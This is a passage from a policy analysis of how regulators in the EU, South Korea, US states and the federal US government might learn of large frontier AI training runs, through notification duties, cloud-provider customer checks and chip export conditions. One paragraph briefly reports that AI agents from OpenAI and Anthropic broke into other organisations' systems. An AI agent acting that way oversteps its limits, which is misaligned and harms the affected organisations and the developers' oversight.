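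Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission's requests about security practices went to some developers of the most advanced models, but she would not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Others got no security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they follow copyright rules. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

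OpenAI and Anthropic were named in October as recipients of information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies received the requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The requests cover the same subjects as the August ones, so they may be the same requests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One incident began inside OpenAI's own testing, so the answer could show how far the Act applies to a company's activities before release.

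Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. No fine or recall has been publicly reported since then. The reported questions do not concern a failure to notify a training run, so the notification duty, which is the part of the law that matters most for a reporting agreement, seems to be untested.

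Limited staff may be one reason for caution. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit with the new powers had 36 people in July. That is plenty for reading notices of a page or two, but very few for examining models built by companies with thousands of employees. A panel of 60 independent experts helps, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) also describes a confidential whistleblower tool. The tool might be the most useful of these for finding an unreported run, because an employee can know about training months before the public sees a model.

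Much less is known about Chinese developers. No public information shows whether any of them has notified the Commission of a model or appointed a representative under the AI Act. The Commission keeps companies' submissions confidential, so the lack of public information is only weak evidence that none has. However, the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, and a complete list would show which Chinese models it knew about.

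The signatures are easier to trace, but people mix up the two codes. The general-purpose AI code helps providers show that they meet the duties described above, including those on systemic risk. The Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed it, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, included no Chinese companies, and there is no public sign that one has joined since.

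The content-transparency code covers the labelling of AI-generated text, pictures and video, not training runs. More than 180 organisations had signed it by August 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about Europe's "conditional need" for Chinese models, notes that no Chinese model developer was among them and that the only Chinese company named was Lenovo. This hints at attitudes to European rules, but it is not evidence that Chinese developers have broken the duty to notify, which binds them whether or not they sign either code.

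The same article equates the threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about 70 billion parameters, which is misleading. Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, a model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP only if it trains on about 24 trillion tokens. Training it on 15 trillion would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it relies on the effects doctrine more openly than the EU AI Act does. It still does not cover Run 1, because that run has no effect in Korea.

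The Korean Act's safety duty starts at 10^26 FLOP of total training compute, ten times the European threshold, and the science ministry adds criteria for how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are. An operator above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The test runs, at 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, are just above the threshold. If the company stopped training two days early, it would finish at 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the duty would not apply.

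The ministry receives an account of the company's risk management. This is more useful than a FLOP figure alone for judging whether a company is careful, but it is not designed to give early warning. For Run 2, it would probably arrive around the time the product launched.

A foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million), or an average of a million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year. These thresholds exempt small companies, which is sensible for most AI products, but they also exempt a small developer with a very large model. A laboratory that is funded by its owner and publishes open weights might meet none of them, while in the EU its compute alone would require it to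 appoint a representative.

South Korea's fine for failing to appoint a domestic representative is at most 30 million won, or about $20,000. At two dollars per chip-hour, that is the cost of renting the cluster used in the test runs for six minutes. The same maximum applies to a company that disobeys a corrective order. The ministry must issue such an order before it can fine a company for neglecting the safety duty. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, so no fine is likely before late January 2027.

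A large company may comply anyway, because it wants good relations with the government of a rich country and a public order from the ministry would be embarrassing. But a company that does not care about its reputation or future business there can treat the fine as a small fee.

### California and New York

Two American states also regulate large developers, and neither limits its law to American ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The original bill used a developer's spending on compute as a test,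 but later amendments introduced California's revenue test.

A Chinese group the size of Alibaba could meet these definitions. A smaller Chinese laboratory might fall below the revenue threshold and avoid the heaviest duties. Read literally, California's definition would include the company in Run 1, because it depends on training and does not mention a market. A court would almost certainly want some connection with California, though, before enforcing the law against a company on another continent.

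Neither law requires developers to give notice of each training run. California comes closer in one respect, because large developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can get some idea of unreleased models from these summaries, whereas the European rules provide this only if the company plans to sell the models. California's penalty can reach $1 million per violation, which is far more than Korea's but far less than the EU's.

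### Would companies leave the market?

Companies can avoid a law that applies through market access by staying out of the market. If they do, Europeans don't get the product and the regulator doesn't get the report, but the training still happens, so a Run 2 in effect becomes a Run 1.

There is some evidence for this worry. Besides the Tencent and Meta licences, there is Google's Bard chatbot, which launched in the EU in July 2023, about two months after it had opened to most of the world. But privacy concerns delayed Bard, and Meta complained in 2024 about an unpredictable regulatory environment in general. It is hard to find a company that stayed out because it had to send the Commission a FLOP estimate. The other duties that come with a systemic-risk model and the chance of a recall are more believable reasons.

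The usual reply is that the EU market, with about 450 million consumers according to the Huxiu article, is too large to leave. A company that leaves loses all its European revenue every year. A fine is at most 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and a company that files the notice and follows the rules pays no fine. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would therefore lose far more by leaving than by paying the maximum fine.

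The reply is much weaker for companies that earn little in the EU. A developer that publishes open weights for prestige, or to please its own government, loses almost nothing by adding a line to its licence that excludes the EU. South Korea, with about 52 million people, offers developers a smaller market than the EU does.

DeepSeek has resisted one foreign privacy regulator and accommodated another. In January 2025 it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A few weeks later South Korea's privacy regulator raised similar concerns. DeepSeek took its app off the Korean app stores, changed its privacy policy and returned in April. So a market of 52 million people was enough to get a Chinese developer to change its practices, at least for an app and on a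 matter of privacy. People in both countries could download the model's weights throughout.

European demand also complicates the threat of a recall. The Huxiu article describes companies moving to Chinese open models because they are cheap and nobody can switch them off remotely. The risk of losing access became clear in June, when American export controls cut off Anthropic's models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. As more companies do this, a recall would hurt European industry more, so Chinese developers have less reason to fear one. But a developer with customers like Siemens also has a European business worth protecting.

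According to an article in Huxiu, a Chinese company that runs its model on European servers may also need permission under China's rules on exporting technology and data. If China tightened those rules, its developers might have to leave the European market even if they wanted to stay, and larger EU fines would not bring them back.

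## American rules on cloud computing for foreign customers

The European and Korean laws don't cover Run 3 because they apply only when a model reaches a market. But the company in that run has to rent its 100,000 chips from a cloud provider in a member country, and the provider's staff, assets and billing records are within reach of that country's courts. The member can order the provider to report the customer without the consent of the customer's government, much as governments order banks to report on account holders.

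*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that American cloud providers hold about 80 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these providers to report foreign customers' large training runs, but it never finished the rule. Since then, the US government has become more interested in barring Chinese customers than in collecting reports on them.

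### The proposed rule of January 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), published on 29 January, was meant to carry out two executive orders. Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers and abandon them before anyone can identify them. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added AI training in 2023. The proposed rule therefore covers training runs as a possible step towards a cyberattack. This is an awkward basis for a general reporting duty and explains several of the rule's gaps.

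The duty would have applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. American resellers and American companies' foreign branches counted as providers. Separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries did not, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice explaining the draft. Companies had argued that the 2021 order did not extend to subsidiaries. An American provider's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore have rented 100,000 chips there to a foreign developer without reporting it, unless it was reselling its parent's service.

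The department could not easily regulate foreign resellers directly, so it worked through their American suppliers. A supplier would have to make each reseller check its customers and pass on reports of large training runs. The supplier would also have to stop supplying any reseller that did not comply.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which the customer connects. It would collect the same details for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning any individual who controls the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would have to verify these details well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. A Chinese developer that set up a Delaware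 company to sign the lease would still have to reveal its controlling owner. Five partners who each owned 20 per cent of a customer could go unnamed if none of them controlled it.

The draft covered large models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and abilities that could help a hacker. It left the technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold, for later. Until then, Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. The test cluster's peak is 100,000 × 10^15, or exactly 10^20, so Run 3 would only just have qualified, and it would not have qualified if it had been split between two data centres.

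A provider had to report once it had "knowledge" of a deal that could lead to such a run. The term comes from export law and also covers having reason to know and being aware of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider that leases 100,000 AI chips to a model developer for a month could hardly claim not to know that they might be used for such a run, but one that leases 5,000 while the customer rents the rest from 19 competitors could claim this more plausibly. The duty also applied if a job started small and grew.

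The provider had to report a transaction within 15 days of it taking place or of learning about it. The draft counted proposed transactions, so the 15 days could begin when a lease was signed, months before training started. If a foreign reseller was involved, the American supplier had 30 days from the transaction. If those 30 days began only on the first day of Run 3, the department would learn of the run as it finished.

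The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, how the model's weights would be protected, and any thefts of weights or code in the past four years. That is most of what a reporting agreement would require, apart from the run's purpose and its safety tests. But a provider can learn of past thefts only by asking the customer, and it would have had to certify that the answer was true.

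### Penalties and the power to cut off customers

The Secretary of Commerce could order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a particular country. The order had to be based on malicious cyber activity, so the Secretary could not have restricted a customer solely for an unreported training run. Providers would have at least 180 days to carry out the order, six times as long as Run 3 lasts, and it would expire after a year unless the department renewed it.

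The penalties for providers were much more serious. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At two dollars per chip-hour, the lease for Run 3 costs $144 million, so a provider that hid it could be fined up to $288 million. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. South Korea's maximum fine, by comparison, is about $20,000. The American department would also have been collecting from companies headquartered in its own country.

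### What happened to the two reporting proposals

Comments on the draft closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks rest on his own 2021 order, which appears to be still in force, so the department could in principle finalize them. In May 2026 King knew of no provider that told the government how much computing it rented to Chinese customers.

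In September 2024 the Commerce Department had also proposed that developers report on themselves. An American company would notify the department each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or had a very large cluster. The department would then send the company questions, including about safety tests and the security of the model's weights. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry, and on the same Biden order. The department did not finalise it before the revocation, and no federal reporting duty has replaced it.

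The two proposals would have worked better together than either alone, because they covered different companies and a developer could report what its cloud provider couldn't see. If a Chinese group's American subsidiary built its own data centre in Virginia, no cloud provider would be involved, but the subsidiary would have had to report itself as an American company. Run 4 was harder to cover, because the September proposal applied to an American company's foreign branches but apparently not to its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. Neither proposal covered Runs 1 and 2.

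### Who is renting

Chinese companies already rent enough computing power to make Run 3 realistic. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, collects the main cases. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later the Financial Times reported Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider. Tan puts the deal at $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model.

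A B200 does a bit more than twice the work of an H100, so INF Tech's chips would need about a year and a half to complete one of the test runs. Tan considers them enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one. Tencent's chips would take about three months, an ordinary length for a big run.

Alibaba and ByteDance train their newest language models on leased chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. ByteDance also rents chips inside the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that ByteDance would be renting about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of 2026. If those chips were all in one place, they would form a bigger cluster than the one in the test runs. But the estimate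 ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, and some of them may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still has a stake.

For China as a whole, King's estimates range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the true figure probably near the low end. Even 670,000 is enough for six test runs at once. This doesn't prove that a Chinese company has carried out a run of 10^26 FLOP on rented chips, since companies also rent chips to answer users' questions. But such wide ranges are a good argument for reporting, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes that argument, calling for know-your-customer checks so that the government can learn the true figures.

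### From reporting to licensing

These rentals were legal. American export controls banned the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, did not count renting remote access to them as exporting. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole.

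The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. As CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains, the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it regulates exports, with licences and penalties. It would restrict no one until BIS wrote the rules.

A reporting rule requires the provider to tell the government about the customer but lets the run go ahead, while a licensing rule prevents the run from starting until the government agrees. Licensing gives the government more power and, if the customer applies, earlier information. But a customer that expects a refusal will rent elsewhere instead of applying, and the government will learn nothing about the run. Tan says that American intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers, and that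 Congress should weigh the loss of this before it blocks access. Licensing that mostly ends in refusals would defeat the purpose of a reporting agreement, though the bill's supporters aim instead to slow Chinese AI down.

The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, from the Republican David McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate bill's definition of a cloud service is too narrow. The definition covers only infrastructure as a service, where customers rent the machines and run their own software. Many providers also offer managed platforms, where the customer supplies data and the provider's software handles the training. A company that couldn't rent 10,000 chips directly might be able to train the same model on them through such a platform. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the definition. The 2024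 proposal had already included a similar example, in which an American company trains a model on a foreign customer's behalf.

The House text has the opposite problem because it appears to cover finished software that people use over the internet, so BIS could also control who uses an American AI model. The US government already placed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, though the legal basis for applying them to remote use was unclear. IAPS doesn't think Congress should necessarily leave software out, but it wants any power to control software use to have clear limits.

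The Senate version also applies only to customers from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 2024 proposal covered every foreign customer, so it would have required a report on a training run by an Emirati or Indian company. The Senate bill would not require one, even if neither country had joined a reporting agreement.

The bill has not become law. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that it had passed only the House. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, had put similar language into an amendment in late June (House Rules Committee, 2026), but that does not seem to have become law either.

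### The Cloud Security Act

A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, is closer to the original idea of having cloud providers report on their customers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced it on 26 June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

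A law that merely permits reports has a purpose because providers are afraid to make them. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) refers to "extraordinary legal risks" for companies that disclose customers' records to the government. Removing those risks would be useful under any reporting system, voluntary or mandatory.

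It is less clear whether the bill would also oblige providers to do anything. Moolenaar said it would "require" them to verify users' identities, while Gottheimer spoke only of giving companies legal clarity. If IANS is right about the reports, a provider could legally choose not to report even its most profitable customer. A bill about suspected misuse might also not cover Run 3, because training a large model is not misuse. There is no public sign of a vote on the bill in either chamber.

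### What the industry objects to

Cloud companies made most of their objections in 2021, when the Commerce Department first asked for views on identity checks. The plan did not yet cover AI training. Most of the 21 comments predicted burdens for providers, and many predicted substantial costs. The department accepted that some companies would have to spend money. It offered to let each provider design checks to suit its own risks, and to waive the identity rules for providers with a good programme against abuse. The exemption did not cover reports on AI training.

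Cost is a fair objection to identity checks on every foreign account, including that of a student who rents one small server, but a weak objection to reports on large training runs. By King's lower estimate, all the chips that China rents would fill fewer than seven clusters of the test size, so there can't be many customers to report, and a provider can afford a few days of a lawyer's time on a $144 million lease. The expensive part of the 2024 draft was meant to address hacking. Tan suggests strict checks for companies already under American restrictions and audits of customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing, which would spare nearly everyone else.

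Some commenters added that clever hackers would get around identity checks. That is probably true of someone renting a single server for a few days. Tan warns that shell companies and disguised internet addresses could also hide a large renter. But any cloud provider's sales staff would question an unknown shell company that asked for 100,000 chips, at least about whether it could pay.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Commenters worried about conflicts with European and Californian data protection law, and the department replied that the information was either unprotected or exempt. European courts, which overturned two earlier data-transfer arrangements, may not agree. Providers generally say they don't look at what customers run, though Tan points out that they have the technical ability. They could report a training run without looking, because their billing records are enough to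 estimate its size. A rule that required providers to report only the customer, place and size of the run would need very little personal data, since the customer is a company.

Several commenters expected foreign customers to move to foreign providers if the US government could cut them off, and Tan thinks the cost of checks could lead foreign data centres to buy Chinese chips. A lack of alternatives makes both less likely. American providers have most of the advanced chips, and Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have very few to export for now. A customer that already rents a large cluster would also have to find another one free. This argument will weaken as other countries build data centres. It also supports reporting customers more than refusing them, because a refused customer has to leave, while one that is only named in a confidential report may not mind.

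Chinese developers might mind even that. Tan believes they already prefer data centres outside the United States because American agencies can see less there.

### When neither the provider nor the data centre is American

Tencent's deal shows the limit of American rules on cloud providers. The provider is Japanese, so the 2024 proposal would have covered it only if it resold an American company's service. If Japan were a member of a reporting agreement, it could require the provider to report and then share the report, whether or not the United States had a rule.

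Without such an agreement, the United States has started to use export controls on chips to regulate foreign companies that rent out computing. Under a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The rule also covers customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, as well as customers whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips.

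Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The Japanese provider's 15,000 B200s far exceed the limit. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one risk losing access to future chips. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's computing over several of its sites if it has linked those sites to work as a unit.

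ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving these countries must now identify their end users. This brings back a know-your-customer check, but for foreign data centre operators with Chinese customers. Foreign governments may resent the rule, and Tan expects objections from Southeast Asian countries in particular, because they would lose revenue and the US government would gain authority over data centres on their soil. Enforcement is also a problem, since BIS already struggles to check where physical chips end up.

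The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, where Chinese companies get about 13 per cent of their remote computing, according to an estimate Rogelberg cites. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent American ones. If that happens, more of these runs will take place where American authorities have the most power to demand a report, though no rule yet requires one.

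The rule also does nothing about customers from other countries. An Emirati developer could rent from a French provider without falling under the rule, and it would also avoid the EU AI Act if it kept the model out of Europe. If the provider and the data centre were both in non-member countries, members would have no provider or data centre operator of their own to ask about the training run. Their only remaining connection to it would be chips that came from a member country, which a data centre full of Huawei chips would not have.

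## American conditions on exporting AI chips

A member country that supplies the chips can influence a training run even if it has no power over the company, the data centre or the market where the model ends up. Its government can refuse to license the sale unless the buyer agrees to terms such as reporting large training runs. The buyer's government doesn't have to agree and no foreign court has to enforce the terms, because a buyer that breaks them gets no more chips.

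The United States has more power than any other country to set conditions on AI chip exports. Nvidia and most of the other leading designers of AI chips are American. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can also require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan with American technology, even when the chip is shipped from one foreign country to another.

American terms of sale could therefore cover Run 1, in which a company trains a model in its own country and keeps it there. The Biden administration wrote similar terms in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped them before any company had to comply.

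### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Companies based in 18 allied countries did not need a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The 18 included Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but only ten of the EU's 27 members; Poland and Portugal were among those left out. BIS would normally refuse a licence for exports to Macau, China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo. The remaining countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on quantity.

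BIS measured quantity in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit score is the same because it does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so this measure avoids the problem that low precision causes for FLOP counts.

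Buyers in the middle group could also go through an approved operator, a data centre company that BIS had vetted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts the limit for one of these at 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. In H100s, the limits for the middle group come to roughly this:

| Route | Limit | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP with all the chips |
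|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 1,700 per buyer per year | 4.7 years |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 per country through 2027 | 58 days |
| Ordinary licences, if the government gives security assurances | up to 100,000 per country | 29 days |
| Approved national operator | 320,000 per company in each country by 2027 | 9 days |

BIS wanted approved operators' clusters to stay about a year behind those used to train the most advanced models. The limits on chip quantity would have slowed 10^26-operation training runs but not prevented them, because a country could have completed one in two months if a single company got its entire ordinary allowance.

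### What approved operators had to disclose

A company from an allied country could get one approval to build data centres almost anywhere. It had to keep at least three quarters of its computing power in allied countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Other companies needed a separate approval for each country, and that country's government first had to reach an arrangement with the US government.

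Twice a year, each approved operator would have told BIS how many advanced chips it had at each facility, including those it had lost or resold. Operators with approval for a single country also had to list their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips were still in that country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. BIS could inspect records on site.

The chip counts would have shown BIS which sites were large enough for a training run, and the customer lists would have narrowed down who might be conducting it, but neither would have been a report on the run itself. The lists also didn't have to include how many chips each customer rented, which could be 50 or 50,000.

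Under the rule, an approved operator needed permission to train a closed model (one with unpublished weights) using 10^26 FLOP or more outside the allied countries, or to rent out computing for such training to a company based outside them. The restriction applied to training "in whole or in part", so operators could not have avoided it by splitting a run between them. An American operator would have needed permission for Run 4 in a country like Brazil, which neither the EU AI Act nor the 2024 cloud proposal would have required. BIS would also have learned about the run from the application before training began.

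However, this restriction was in the terms for approved operators. A company that bought chips under its country's ordinary allowance would not have been bound by it unless BIS put a similar condition in the licence. A French company could have trained a model of any size in France without telling the US government. The rule also gave other governments no right to see what BIS learned, so the United States would have been the only member of a reporting agreement to get the information.

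The same 10^26 threshold applied to exports of closed models' weights. BIS would normally refuse a licence to send them outside the allied countries, and it extended this control to foreign models trained on American chips. A Brazilian company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to copy the weights to a server in India. If Run 2 produced a closed model, a licence application might have given BIS a second chance to learn about it. But the company could have sold online access from its servers at home or published the weights without a licence.

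BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, and it knew of no open model above 10^26 FLOP. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model. As open models improved, the effective threshold would have risen above 10^26 without an amendment to the rule. This makes sense for preventing theft, since nobody needs to steal a model that is worse than a free one. If a reporting agreement had the same exemption, one good open release could exempt all four test runs from reporting.

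### Why Washington dropped the rule

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The diplomatic complaint is plausible, because the rule grouped most EU members with countries that have no alliance with the United States. The complaint about burdens is fair in part, but weak when applied to the paperwork. BIS expected only about 800 additional filings, on forms that take at most an hour and a half each. The main burdens were lost sales and the demanding security standards for data centres. A future administration could remove both and keep the reports.

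Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS stopped enforcing the rule immediately but did not formally repeal it until late 2026. Because the rule never took practical effect, nobody knows how honest or useful operators' reports would have been.

On the day it dropped the rule, BIS also reminded exporters that older "catch-all" controls can apply to chips used for training AI models (summarised in Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). These controls depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's purpose, so they give sellers a reason to ask about it, but they don't require buyers to report a training run.

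### The Gulf agreements and later rules

While visiting the Gulf that same week, President Trump announced large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. Either company's full purchase would be enough for a 10^26 run in about five weeks, and would exceed the Diffusion Rule's ordinary allowance for a whole country.

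The approvals came with security and reporting requirements, but the department did not publish the details. Its public statements were mostly about keeping the chips from unauthorized users, which suggests that the reports cover where the chips are rather than what they compute. Nothing public indicates that either company or its government must disclose a training run. They might well agree to do so if the United States asked, since both countries badly want the chips and the Emirates signed the September call for control of frontier models.

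The department sent a draft of a general replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The stated aim was a "more streamlined framework", but the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. An official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) called the discussions preliminary. The text wasn't published, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have required buyers to disclose training runs.

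The US government may have lost track of some of the chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that such sales require a licence, while Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. Officials are unlikely to know what a buyer trained if they cannot agree on whether the sale needed a licence.

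The November 2026 rule that restricts data centres with Chinese customers also tightened controls on chip sales. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. It also extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sold there might end up in China. American companies can still buy chips for their data centres in those five countries without a licence, but the exporter must report the sale.

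These reports show who received the chips, but neither the buyer nor its government has to disclose anything about training runs. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so it could probably ask large buyers for notice of runs above 10^26 FLOP without a new law.

The government could also add a reporting condition to the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and software abroad. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by late August 2026 but had not publicly chosen any, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Adding the condition would be easier before the first packages go out.

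### The Secure Chips Agreement

In all these measures, one government sets terms for its own purposes. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chip-producing countries jointly use their control over chip exports to get other countries to regulate frontier AI.

Each country's rules would require developers to notify the government before a frontier run. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common standards and check whether countries met them. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that failed could fix its rules and apply again. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts what nuclear goods can be exported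 to states that don't comply with the atomic agency's safeguards.

Suppose Brazil wants 100,000 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, its government would have had to assure Washington that it would protect the chips. Under Belfield's agreement, Brazil would join to get the chips, and as a member it would have to require reports on large runs and show that it enforced the requirement. A Brazilian company carrying out Run 1 would then report to its own government, which has full authority over it, so no foreign regulator would have to claim jurisdiction.

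Only a few countries would have to agree to start this, because the important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He expects these countries to join, partly because they would not want a "compute haven" undercutting their own rules.

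He would build the system in four steps. Six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, would first report transfers to a registry in which each advanced chip has its own identity number. Auditors would then check at random whether the chips were where the registry said. Later chips would have built-in security features, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last step. The early steps would be useful even if members never took the last one, because members could use the registry to see where a large run is physically possible.

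Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling, more efficient algorithms and domestic chip industries. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could also resent a system that divides states into those that may have the technology and those that may not.

His argument about China is less convincing. He says the agreement would be fairer to China than today's controls because China could get chips by complying. But he also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. If the Chinese government expects to be refused chips whatever it does, it has no reason to report anything. The incentive would work only if the United States were willing to sell China advanced chips after certification, and American policy in late 2026 is moving away from such sales.

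### Who still needs American chips

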